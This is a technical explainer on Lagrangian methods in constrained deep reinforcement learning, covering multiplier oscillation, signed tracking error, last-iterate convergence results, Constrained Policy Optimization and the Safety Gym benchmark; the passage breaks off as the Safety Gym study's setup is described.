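# Target-tracking failures in Lagrangian constrained deep reinforcement learning

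## Cost limits, multipliers and the meaning of tracking error

In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a measured cost within a limit. In the deep version, a neural network chooses the actions. Engineers use it when a task has both a goal and something to avoid. For example, a wireless network controller should send data as fast as possible without exceeding its energy budget. The most common training methods give the cost an adjustable weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, which they raise while the cost is above the limit and lower while it is below. In theory this finds the best behavior that respects the limit, but in practice the measured cost often overshoots the limit, swings around it for long stretches of training, or settles some distance above or below it.

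A simulated robot in Safety Gym illustrates the problem. Ray, Achiam and Amodei built this set of test environments at OpenAI and described it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot moves on a flat floor, with one motor to turn and another to drive forwards or backwards. It earns reward for approaching and reaching a goal circle, and each time it arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The floor also has hazards, which are circles the robot can drive through. Each step inside a hazard costs 1 and every other step costs 0. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot should spend no more than 25 of them in hazards on average. The layout changes every episode, so memorizing one safe path doesn't help.

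### The constrained problem

The robot acts according to a policy π, which takes in the sensor readings and assigns a probability to each possible action. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and the expected return J(π) is its average over the episodes that π produces. The expected cost J_C(π) is the average sum of costs per episode.

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. Most versions include a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that shrinks rewards the further away they are. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit d. With a single cost, the problem reads:

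maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

For the robot, d is 25, so training should find the policy with the highest expected return among those that average at most 25 hazard steps.

The best policy within the cost limit may have to be random. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the difficulties of the field. Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has only two behaviors, a slow one that costs 0 and a fast one that costs 50. The best policy would toss a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between them. Its average cost would be exactly 25, although each episode would cost either 0 or 50.

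Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each hazard step is an alternative to setting a limit, but Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out before training which penalty yields an average of 25. The robot drives through hazards if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing useful if it is too large. A limit lets the designer state the requirement as an average number of hazard steps and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm.

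### The Lagrangian and the integral update

The standard way to find the penalty starts by folding the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

This expression is the Lagrangian, L, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training searches for the policy that maximizes L and the λ that minimizes it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which alternates a gradient ascent step for the policy with a descent step for λ. While λ is fixed, the term λd is constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. The policy step is then ordinary reinforcement learning on the original reward minus λ times the cost, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out. λ is thus an exchange rate between cost and reward, so at λ = 0.2, a step in a hazard cancels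 0.2 units of reward.

The step for λ is a single line, given here in the form that appears in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ moves. If η = 0.01, λ is 0.50 and a batch of episodes averages 65 hazard steps, the violation is 40 and λ rises to 0.90. If the next batch averages 15, λ drops only to 0.80. The maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the robot for entering hazards.

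Engineers call this an integral update (it is also known as dual ascent) because, as long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all violations so far, where a cost below the limit counts as a negative violation. A λ that has built up during a long violation therefore stays high after the violation ends, which causes the oscillation. A positive λ stops changing only when J_C equals d exactly, so the algorithm treats d as a target even though the designer specified it as an upper limit. At a cost of 15, which is below the limit, the rule keeps reducing the penalty, and the robot drifts back towards the hazards.

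Constrained Markov decision processes have a zero duality gap, which means that solving for the best λ also solves the original problem. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) adds that the policy must adapt much faster than λ, so that it has settled before λ changes again. Training runs usually don't meet this condition, because they change λ after every batch, whether or not the policy has caught up. They also estimate J_C from few episodes. For the robot, Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps per batch, or 30 episodes.

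Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), appears in almost every experiment on the subject. It picks each new policy by maximizing an estimate of the improvement while capping the policy's average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the old one. The policies within the cap form the trust region. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) says a trust region is needed because neural policies can collapse after a single bad update.

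Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO) as a simpler alternative in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each action, for instance to between 0.8 and 1.2. Moving the policy further from the old one beyond that range doesn't improve the objective, which removes the incentive for large changes without forbidding them.

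A critic is a neural network that learns to estimate how much reward or cost will follow from a given state. Training compares the outcome of an action with the critic's estimate and uses the difference, called the advantage, to make the policy choose that action more or less often.

PPO combined with a multiplier is called PPO-Lagrangian, or PPO-Lag. OmniSafe's version trains one critic for reward and one for cost, then updates the policy on a blend of the two advantages, (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ), so cost gets half the weight at λ = 1 and nine tenths at λ = 9. The policy and multiplier updates normally use different measures of cost. The multiplier update uses the undiscounted sum of costs per episode, while the policy update relies on a cost critic that works with discounted costs. At γ = 0.99, a steady cost of 0.025 per step that adds up to 25 over the episode comes to only about 2.5 after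 discounting.

### Four senses of holding a limit

A report that a method held the robot's cost to 25 could refer to the cost during training, the cost of the final policy, the cost of individual episodes, or the cost if someone ran the training again. Success in one of these senses does not imply success in the others.

Cost during training matters most when the robot learns in the real world, where every hazard step does harm. Ray and colleagues measure it by the cost rate, the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. A rate of 0.025 corresponds to a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Another measure is the violation rate, the share of training during which measured cost is above the limit. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists the violation rate alongside the worst single violation and the total excess cost, and warns that multiplier methods may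 break the limit while λ is still adapting.

People who train in simulation and deploy afterwards care about the last iterate, the policy at the final training step. Lu and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees for multiplier methods instead cover a mixture, in which every policy from training is stored and one is drawn at random for each episode. If the cost limit is 25 and training alternates between policies with costs of 5 and 45, the mixture averages 25 and the theorem holds, yet every policy in it is 20 away from the limit. To avoid storing thousands of networks, practitioners deploy only the last one, which the guarantee does not cover.

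Published "final" costs can hide the same problem. Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of training. With their settings, this window covers 1.75 million steps, or about 87 rounds of data collection and updating, so a swing in cost that fits inside it largely cancels out. Averaging is reasonable because a single batch is noisy, but the result describes a stretch of training better than it describes the one network that gets deployed.

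The limit applies to average cost, so it also doesn't control how cost is spread across episodes. A robot that spends 25 steps in hazards every episode meets the limit, and so does one that avoids hazards in 39 episodes out of 40 but spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a hazard. A designer who objects to the second robot needs a different constraint, such as a cap on the probability of a very high-cost episode or on the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes.

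The initial network weights and the sampled actions depend on a random seed, and two training runs that differ only in the seed can produce very different results. In one of the tests by Spoor and colleagues, where the robot has to press buttons under a cost limit of 25, ten seeds averaged 24.85 with a standard deviation of 8.39. The average is within the limit, but if the seeds scatter roughly evenly around it, nearly half of them exceeded the limit. An engineer who trains one robot uses only one seed, so an average within the limit doesn't guarantee that this robot will meet it.

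### Limits, targets and signed error

If the target is treated as a limit, only excess cost counts as a miss, so a robot that averages 15 has not missed it. Ray and colleagues defend this reading for safety, arguing that past a certain point, lowering the cost further does not make a system safer in any useful sense. Their violation score therefore counts every shortfall as zero. A shortfall can still be a sign of lost return, because a robot that stays far inside its limit may be taking unnecessary detours.

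When the goal is to hit a target, a miss in either direction is an error. If a household robot should buy 21 apples a week, buying 30 is as much a mistake as buying 12. The natural measure is the signed tracking error, which is the achieved level minus the target level. At a target of 25, an achieved cost of 40 gives an error of +15, and an achieved cost of 15 gives −10. The sign matters because overshooting and undershooting have different causes and need different fixes.

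Averages can hide tracking error entirely. Imagine two training runs, each measured at eight equally spaced checks against a level of 25.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the eight checks | 24, 26, 25, 25, 24, 26, 25, 25 | 60, 5, 45, 0, 50, 5, 30, 5 |
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
| Average signed error | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of the error, ignoring sign | 0.5 | 21.25 |
| Violation rate | 25% | 50% |
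| Largest excess | +1 | +35 |
| Error at the last check | 0 | −20 |

The runs have the same average cost and therefore the same cost rate. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of their measure and call the oscillating run clearly the less desirable one. The violation rate separates the two only weakly, because an excess of 1 counts the same as an excess of 35. Run B even looks better if the last check is treated as a test of a limit, because it ends at a safe cost of 5. If training had stopped one check earlier, Run B would have ended at 30 and failed. Only the size of the error shows how far apart the runs are. A third run that stayed at 15 throughout would have a violation rate of zero but miss the target by 10 at every check.

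The distinction matters particularly to people who want artificial agents that do not maximize anything. The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs "aspiration-based" agents. Such an agent is given a level to reach, for example an expected return of exactly 50, and has no reason to go beyond it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) explains that an agent that maximizes a flawed objective tends to take extreme actions that nobody intended. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* distinguishes this approach from satisficing, in which the agent must reach at least a given level and may still maximize. It also warns that meeting the target on average is not enough, since an agent told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature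 could do so by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The project has proved that its planning algorithms meet a feasible target when the agent's model of the world is correct. A neural network that learns from experience has no such model, and *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* reports that the project's first attempts with learning agents had problems with the learning algorithms. If an aspiration-based agent overshoots its target, that is itself a safety failure, because the design depends on the return stopping at the level the designer set.

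## Why the multiplier oscillates: a small worked model

The integral update can overshoot and oscillate even with exact cost measurements and no neural network, because of how the policy and λ affect each other. A model with a single variable is enough to show this.

### The differential multiplier method

Platt and Barr analyzed these dynamics in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988) for small neural networks that had to satisfy a constraint exactly. The goal is to minimize a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, where x is the list of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, x would be the policy network's weights, f the negative expected return, and g the violation J_C − d. The function f + λg is then the usual Lagrangian with its sign reversed, so training should lower it.

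Moving downhill in both x and λ fails. At any x that breaks the constraint, f + λg falls without end as λ runs off towards plus or minus infinity, and the resulting λ pushes x further from the constraint. Platt and Barr therefore reversed the sign for λ, so that x moves downhill while λ moves uphill:

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

The dots mark rates of change over training time, and ∇ is the gradient. The second line is the integral update in continuous form. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added the constant α, the multiplier's step size, when they brought the analysis to reinforcement learning. (OmniSafe's formula calls it η, a letter that stands below for the policy's step size.) Differentiating the first line and substituting the second gives a single equation:

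ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term pulls x back towards the constraint, and α sets the spring's stiffness. The middle term is the friction, and its strength depends on the damping matrix A, which measures the curvature of f and g through their second derivatives. The energy is ½|ẋ|² + ½αg², and it changes at the rate −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite, meaning that motion in any direction meets friction, the system loses energy until x comes to rest on the constraint.

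Platt and Barr tested the method on one problem with friction and one without. In the first, a closed loop of 600 points had to pass through 120 cities by a short route. The loop's squared length curves upward, which gave the system friction, and it settled on tours about 6% longer than those from simulated annealing, a standard search method. The second problem, recovering a grid of zeros and ones from a noisy signal, had a linear objective, so it provided no friction. The basic method oscillated without damping until they added a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation.

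### One variable without friction

Now let x be the cost itself, and suppose that each unit of cost brings exactly one unit of return. The Lagrangian is x − λ(x − d), and its slope in x is 1 − λ. The equations become:

ẋ = 1 − λ

λ̇ = α(x − d)

Together they give ẍ = −α(x − d). Return and cost are both linear in x, so A is zero and there is no damping. The cost oscillates around the limit forever with a period of 2π/√α, about 63 updates at α = 0.01. With a limit of 25, a starting cost of 35 and a starting λ of 1, one cycle runs as follows.

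| Updates | 0 | 16 | 31 | 47 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 35 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| λ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct values are a cost of 25 and a λ of 1, and the system never has both at once. When the cost first returns to 25, λ is at its peak of 2, so the cost keeps falling. By the time λ has come down to 1, the cost has fallen to 15. λ trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag in the training curves of a simulated robot, and they describe it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

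In this model, a smaller α makes the overshoot larger and the cycle longer. If training starts with the cost at the limit and λ = 0, the cost rises to 1/√α above the limit before it starts to fall. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore raises the overshoot from 10 to 100 and makes the cycle ten times as long.

The swings are damped if each further unit of cost adds a little less return than the one before. Suppose the return is x − (k/2)(x − d)². The equation is now ẍ + kẋ + α(x − d) = 0, where k is the damping. At k = 0.02, each swing is about half the size of the previous one. At k = 2√α (0.2 in this example) and above, the cost settles without oscillating. A slower multiplier does help in this case, because a smaller α lowers the curvature needed to prevent oscillation. If the return instead curves upward, so that each further unit of cost adds more return than the last, k is negative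 and the swings grow.

Real training moves in steps, which makes matters worse. Suppose each update computes both new values from the old ones:

x ← x + η(1 − λ)

λ ← λ + α(x − d)

The update matrix has eigenvalues 1 ± i√(ηα). Their imaginary part makes each update rotate the pair (x, λ) around the solution. With x and λ suitably scaled, each update also multiplies the pair's distance from the solution by the eigenvalues' magnitude, √(1 + ηα). This factor is above 1 for any positive step sizes, so the path spirals outward. Each step follows the tangent of a circle around the solution and so lands slightly outside it. With η = 1 and α = 0.01, the distance grows by 0.5% per update, or 37% per cycle. The growth eventually stops because λ can't go below zero, leaving a permanent cycle in which the cost ranges from about 12 to 36.

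The order of the updates also matters. If the multiplier step uses the cost of the policy that has just been updated, the eigenvalues have magnitude 1, so the swings neither grow nor shrink. Curvature can turn the spiral inward, but with simultaneous updates this requires k to be larger than α. For a given curvature, a fast enough multiplier therefore spirals outward.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) uses an equivalent example, in which one player picks x to minimize xy and the other picks y to maximize it. Plain gradient steps diverge from the solution at any step size. The paper also includes a learning task with the same structure as the one-variable model. The task has two states, the reward is also the cost, and the limit allows the agent to collect the reward at most half the time. A standard multiplier method oscillated on this task without settling.

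Like the straight-line model, every constrained Markov decision process is linear if one describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of (discounted) time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so neither has any curvature. Curvature does appear when the variables are the weights of a neural network, but it isn't guaranteed to have the sign that damps oscillation. It also changes during training, because A contains λ.

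### Two policies and no right multiplier

The second cause of oscillation remains even if training finds the best policy for every λ. Suppose the robot from the earlier example, which can go slowly at a cost of 0 (behavior A) or fast at a cost of 50 (behavior B) under a limit of 25, gets a return of 0 from A and 10 from B. The Lagrangian is 25λ for A and 10 − 25λ for B, which are equal at λ = 0.2. The best policy is B when λ is below 0.2, which puts the cost 25 over the limit, and A when λ is above 0.2, which puts the cost 25 under the limit with a return of 0.

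The best policy within the limit is still the coin toss between A and B, which has a return of 5. If p is the probability of B, the Lagrangian equals 25λ + p(10 − 50λ). At the correct multiplier, λ = 0.2, the second term vanishes and the Lagrangian is 5 for every p. The multiplier therefore doesn't determine which policy to use, because pure A, pure B and every mixture of them maximize the Lagrangian equally, with costs from 0 to 50.

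In this example, the best achievable return is d/5 for any limit d up to 50. The correct multiplier λ is the rate at which this return rises with the limit, so it is 0.2 whether the limit is 10, 25 or 40.

The integral update then makes training alternate between A and B. With a multiplier step size of 0.001 and a starting λ of 0.19, training picks B, the violation of 25 raises λ to 0.215, training picks A, and λ drops back to 0.19. This cycle repeats forever, with the cost alternating between 50 and 0. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 0.2, but the cost still alternates between 50 and 0. If training instead changes p gradually in proportion to the slope 10 − 50λ, the result is the frictionless oscillator again, with p in place of x.

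*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows such an oscillation on a task with only two actions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial case. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or go back. Choosing between the two options with a fair coin at every step solves the problem. Each region's multiplier acts as a reward for time spent there, while time at the base earns 1. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the base whenever it can. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy never leaves that region. If both equal 1, all policies tie.

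They then trained an agent on this task with gradient steps for both the policy and the multipliers, over 400,000 runs of ten steps each. The time spent in each region averaged out correctly, but the policy kept jumping between extremes. It also switched late. One multiplier passed 1 at around run 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until around run 390,000 because it first had to relearn the other behavior. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violation larger. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that, in general, stopping such a method at a chosen step doesn't guarantee that the current policy is close to optimal.

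Moskovitz and colleagues argue that ties of this kind should be common. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. The best policy under a constraint often needs randomness, and it must also be optimal for the unconstrained problem at the correct λ. In those cases, at least two policies are optimal at the correct λ. Choosing a good λ and then running ordinary reinforcement learning with it is therefore unreliable. They discuss this error under the name "scalarization fallacy".

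### What the theory guarantees

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the smallest value of the maximized Lagrangian, taken over all λ, equals the best return within the limit. The duality gap is the difference between these two values, which are both 5 in the two-policy example. The theorem requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which is that at least one policy stays strictly inside the limit. The proof uses the fact that any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which makes the gap zero.

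A neural network can represent only some policies, which creates a small duality gap. Paternain and colleagues bound this gap by a constant times ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the network's worst-state error in approximating an arbitrary policy. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies ε by 100. They also point out that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell curve over actions, so they can't closely approximate every policy. For example, a single bell curve can't represent an even choice between passing a hazard on the left and passing it on the right.

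Uncertainty about the environment can also cause a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the policy must handle a range of transition probabilities. The best policy again switches at a threshold value of λ, but here the gap closes only if the range shrinks to a single value.

A zero gap doesn't guarantee that training will reach the solution, and the convergence proofs rely on a slow multiplier. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) introduced this type of analysis, using the theory of random processes that run at several speeds. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) extended it to policies such as neural networks. In the 2018 method, the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly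 and the multiplier slowest. The step sizes shrink over time, and the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must go to zero. Under these conditions, training converges with probability 1 to a fixed point, which respects the limit if every local minimum of the cost does. The fixed point may not have the highest return, and the theorem doesn't bound how many steps training needs to get close to it.

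Tessler and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots that had to keep average motor torque below 25%. Five finished between 24% and 26.7%, and three of those were slightly above the limit. The sixth, a four-legged "ant", finished at 15.2%, nearly 10 percentage points below it. A robot can always meet a torque limit by switching off its motors, so the condition on local minima is plausible here. Even so, some robots finished above the limit and others below it, and the ant had the largest error.

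The multiplier must change slowly, so, as Stooke and colleagues note, many policies may violate the limit during training before the penalty takes full effect. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) proved a bound for a constant multiplier step size, but it covers the best λ that occurs during training, which may not be the last. The bound also includes the average error in optimizing the policy, which they control by assuming that the negated Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy weights. This is the same as assuming that Platt and Barr's matrix A always supplies friction, and Chen and colleagues say that the assumption generally doesn't hold in reinforcement learning.

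Their experiments also show that the best learning rate for the policy depends on λ. For a simulated car with a cost limit of 10, PPO-Lagrangian did better with a learning rate of 0.0006 when λ was fixed at 1, and with 0.0003 when it was fixed at 5. No single learning rate is therefore best throughout a run in which λ moves between such values.

The guarantees for averages over training hold if the policy and the multiplier both follow ordinary gradient methods on the occupancy-measure form of the problem, and the multiplier need not be slow. Averaging the network weights cannot replace storing every policy, because the averaged network's behavior is not the average of the individual networks' behaviors. When Moskovitz and colleagues averaged the weights on their two-state task, the averaged network did not converge. Averaging over seeds can also hide the oscillation. In their experiment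 with a simulated walker under a height limit, the mean curve over several seeds looked stable, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

### Making the last policy converge

Moskovitz and colleagues' ReLOAD method replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This "optimistic" gradient is an estimate of the next gradient, based on the assumption that the next change will resemble the last one. Using it makes the spiral go inward instead of outward. In the one-variable model with η = 1 and α = 0.01, each cycle is about 27% smaller than the one before, instead of about 37% larger.

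Both the policy and the multiplier have to use the optimistic gradient. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that, on some problems, pairing one optimistic player with one ordinary player fails to converge. In the one-variable model, optimism in λ alone barely changes the size of the swings. It adds the latest change in cost, with weight α, to the multiplier update. A larger weight damps the swings, and PID control of the multiplier makes use of this.

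With neural networks, ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous critic to evaluate the old and new estimates on the same sampled data. It also needs a trust region; without one, it failed to converge even on the two-state task. In a game where a paddle catches falling balls, Moskovitz and colleagues set a limit on time in the three leftmost columns that allowed roughly one trip there per episode. The standard method alternated between lingering on the left, which broke the limit, and ignoring the balls that fell there. ReLOAD stayed on the right until the last moment, then caught the ball on the left without exceeding the limit. With ReLOAD, the walker with a height limit learned to move forward on its knees.

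ReLOAD also ended with the highest average score on each of five harder control tasks, against baselines that included PID control and a fixed λ taken from earlier runs. The score was the task reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. Keeping cost below the limit lowered the score only if it reduced the reward, so the score is only indirect evidence of how closely ReLOAD tracks a level.

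*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence rates for the last iterate of two methods that update the policy and the multiplier at the same speed. The first adds curvature by rewarding randomness in the policy and shrinking λ slightly at every step, both with strength τ. In the one-variable model, the shrinkage changes the multiplier update to λ̇ = α(x − d) − τλ. The swings then die out, but the cost settles τ/α above the limit, which is a permanent excess of 2 at α = 0.01 and τ = 0.02.

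Ding and colleagues keep this bias small by choosing a small τ and even smaller steps. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of both the best return and the limit, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many updates. Setting a slightly stricter limit can offset the remaining violation.

The second method is optimistic, like ReLOAD, and in theory far faster, since the number of updates grows only with the square of log(1/ε). The proof assumes that all optimal policies share the same state-visit frequencies and that an episode can start in any state. Lu and colleagues note that the rate also depends on constants that may be arbitrarily large. In a small test with equal step sizes, the optimistic method hardly oscillated and reached the highest return. The first method oscillated early on, then settled at a slightly lower return.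 A standard multiplier method was still oscillating at the end of the test and violated the constraint.

Lu and colleagues removed the requirement about starting states and reduced the number of updates for a method with deliberate curvature to roughly 1/ε^3.5, if the initial policy is good. Their main results and those of Ding and colleagues apply to policies stored as a table with one probability for each state and action. Both groups also cover log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features, but only if the features represent the required values almost perfectly. The permitted error shrinks as ε⁸ for Ding and colleagues and as ε⁴ for Lu and colleagues, which at ε = 0.1 is about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, up to constants.

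Deep networks meet few of these conditions. They learn their own features, so nobody can certify errors of that size in advance. ReLOAD's theorem applies to direct updates of the occupancy measure, where the problem is linear, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for the version that updates a policy. The theorems for the tabular case assume exact returns and costs, whereas deep training estimates both from limited samples. Noise is a particular concern for optimistic methods, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one. If the errors in the two gradients are independent, this makes the variance five times as large.

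How much a method oscillates also depends on where the limit lies. When the limit is near the lowest or highest achievable cost, the best policy is usually a single, nearly deterministic one, so there is little to switch between. Moskovitz and colleagues report that the limits in an established set of robot control benchmarks were extreme in order to avoid oscillation. Good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform with targets in the middle of the range, where the best policy is more likely to be a mixture.

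## Constrained Policy Optimization on the Safety Gym benchmark

The integral update accumulates past violations in λ, so λ lags behind the cost. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead computes a new weight on cost at each update, using only the latest batch of episodes, and chooses a step that should leave the new policy within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Joshua Achiam and colleagues, introduced it as the first general-purpose policy search method guaranteed to nearly satisfy the limit at every update. In the Safety Gym study, which Achiam co-wrote two years later, CPO broke the limit on almost every task, while ordinary multiplier methods roughly met it.

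### One CPO update

Ideally, each update would choose the policy with the highest return among those that are close to the current one and within the limit. That would require knowing the cost of policies that nobody has run yet. CPO estimates it from the current policy's episodes:

predicted J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + (average of A_C)/(1 − γ)

Here π_k is the current policy, and A_C is the cost advantage, the extra future cost of an action compared with the current policy's usual behavior. The average uses the new policy's actions but the states visited by the current policy, so the estimate ignores that the new policy will visit different states. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the same estimates, notes that they have the correct value and slope at the current policy, so they are reliable only for small steps. CPO predicts the return in the same way.

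It then treats both predictions as linear in the network's weights. Let Δ be the change in the weights, g the gradient of the predicted return, b the gradient of the predicted cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the current violation. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The update solves:

maximize g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second is the trust region, whose size is δ. With a single cost, the problem has an exact solution:

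Δ = (1/κ) H⁻¹(g − λb)

κ scales the step to fit the trust region, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. When the trust region and the cost constraint both bind, λ = (r + κc)/s, where c is the current violation, r = gᵀH⁻¹b measures how much pursuing return raises the cost, and s = bᵀH⁻¹b measures how strongly the cost responds to the weights. The formula does not include earlier violations.

A policy with two weights illustrates the effect. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so a step has length at most 1. Each unit of the first weight adds 3 to the return and 10 to the cost. Each unit of the second adds 4 to the return and nothing to the cost. The cost limit is 25.

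| Current cost | Change in the two weights | Predicted change in return | Predicted cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.6, +0.8 | +5.0 | 16 | 0 |
| 20 | +0.5, +0.87 | +4.96 | 25 | 0.07 |
| 30 | −0.5, +0.87 | +1.96 | 25 | 0.53 |
| 40 | −1, 0 | −3.0 | 30 | none |

At a cost of 10 the limit plays no part, and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At 20 that step would raise the cost to 26, so CPO bends it slightly. At 30 it lowers the first weight and still gains return through the second. At 40 no permitted step can remove the violation of 15, because a step of length 1 changes the cost by at most 10. CPO then ignores the return and takes a recovery step, which lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows:

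Δ = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

The multiplier jumps immediately from 0.07 to 0.53 when the cost rises from 20 to 30, whereas an integral update with a step size of 0.01 would add 0.05 for the violation of 5.

In a real network, H has a row and a column for each weight. With thousands of weights, it is too large to invert, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method. Finally, a backtracking line search shortens the step until the estimated cost and KL divergence satisfy their conditions. This catches errors from the linear approximation but not sampling noise or the effect of visiting new states, because the search reuses the batch that produced the step.

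The lack of memory also has a drawback, because a constant error in CPO's predictions becomes a constant tracking error. Suppose the true cost is always 5 above the prediction. From a cost of 30, CPO aims for 25 but ends up at 30 again, and repeats this at every later update. An integral update would keep raising λ until the measured cost fell to 25.

### The worst-case bound

*Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that if an update solves the problem exactly, before the linear approximations, the new policy satisfies:

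J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²

The quantity ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. If ε_C = 0.1, one action from the new policy changes expected future cost by at most a tenth of a hazard step in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible excess is then 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.0001, or about 140.

The bound allows an excess of about 140, far above the cost limit of 25. The gap is wider still in discounted cost, which is what the bound applies to. A cost of 25 spread evenly over an episode is only about 2.5 when discounted, and a robot that spends every time step in a hazard can't exceed 100. The bound therefore permits more than the worst possible behavior. Reducing the excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and so policy updates about 140 times shorter. At γ = 0.995, the value used in the original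 experiments, the excess is about 560.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that builds the worst-case error into the constraint, so that every policy stays within the limit if the first one does. They knew its steps would be too small to be practical, so CPO takes larger steps and gives up that guarantee. *ProSh* (2025) raises the same objection to trust-region methods in general. It argues that their bounds are useful only when the region is small, and that the methods don't formally guarantee a safe update even late in training.

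CPO nevertheless did well in its original experiments. In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip. In the other, they collected apples and avoided bombs. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. With the simplest robot, a point mass, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. The comparison method used an integral update for λ with the same trust region. It kept a four-legged "ant" roughly within the limit until around update 350, when the ant learned to run. The correct λ then rose faster than the integral update could follow, and the cost spiked. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the point robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their return.

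In most of these experiments, both methods constrained the sum of the cost and a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, which added a safety margin. When CPO held this sum at 10, the true cost was therefore somewhat lower. Without the margin, CPO did not quite stay within the limit.

### The 2019 Safety Gym study

Ray and colleagues built a harder test that combines three robots with three tasks at two levels of difficulty, for a total of 18 constrained environments. The robots are the simple Point robot from the earlier example, a two-wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo with three controls per leg. The tasks are to reach goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a goal. Depending on the task, each step has a cost of 1 if the robot enters a hazard, touches a fragile vase or a pillar, presses a wrong button or gets hit by a moving "gremlin". The harder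 level has more of these dangers.

All constrained methods used a cost limit of 25 and were run with three random seeds per environment. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, or about 333 batches, and Doggo for 100 million. CPO ran without the learned safety margin. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that their results may not be the best each algorithm can achieve.

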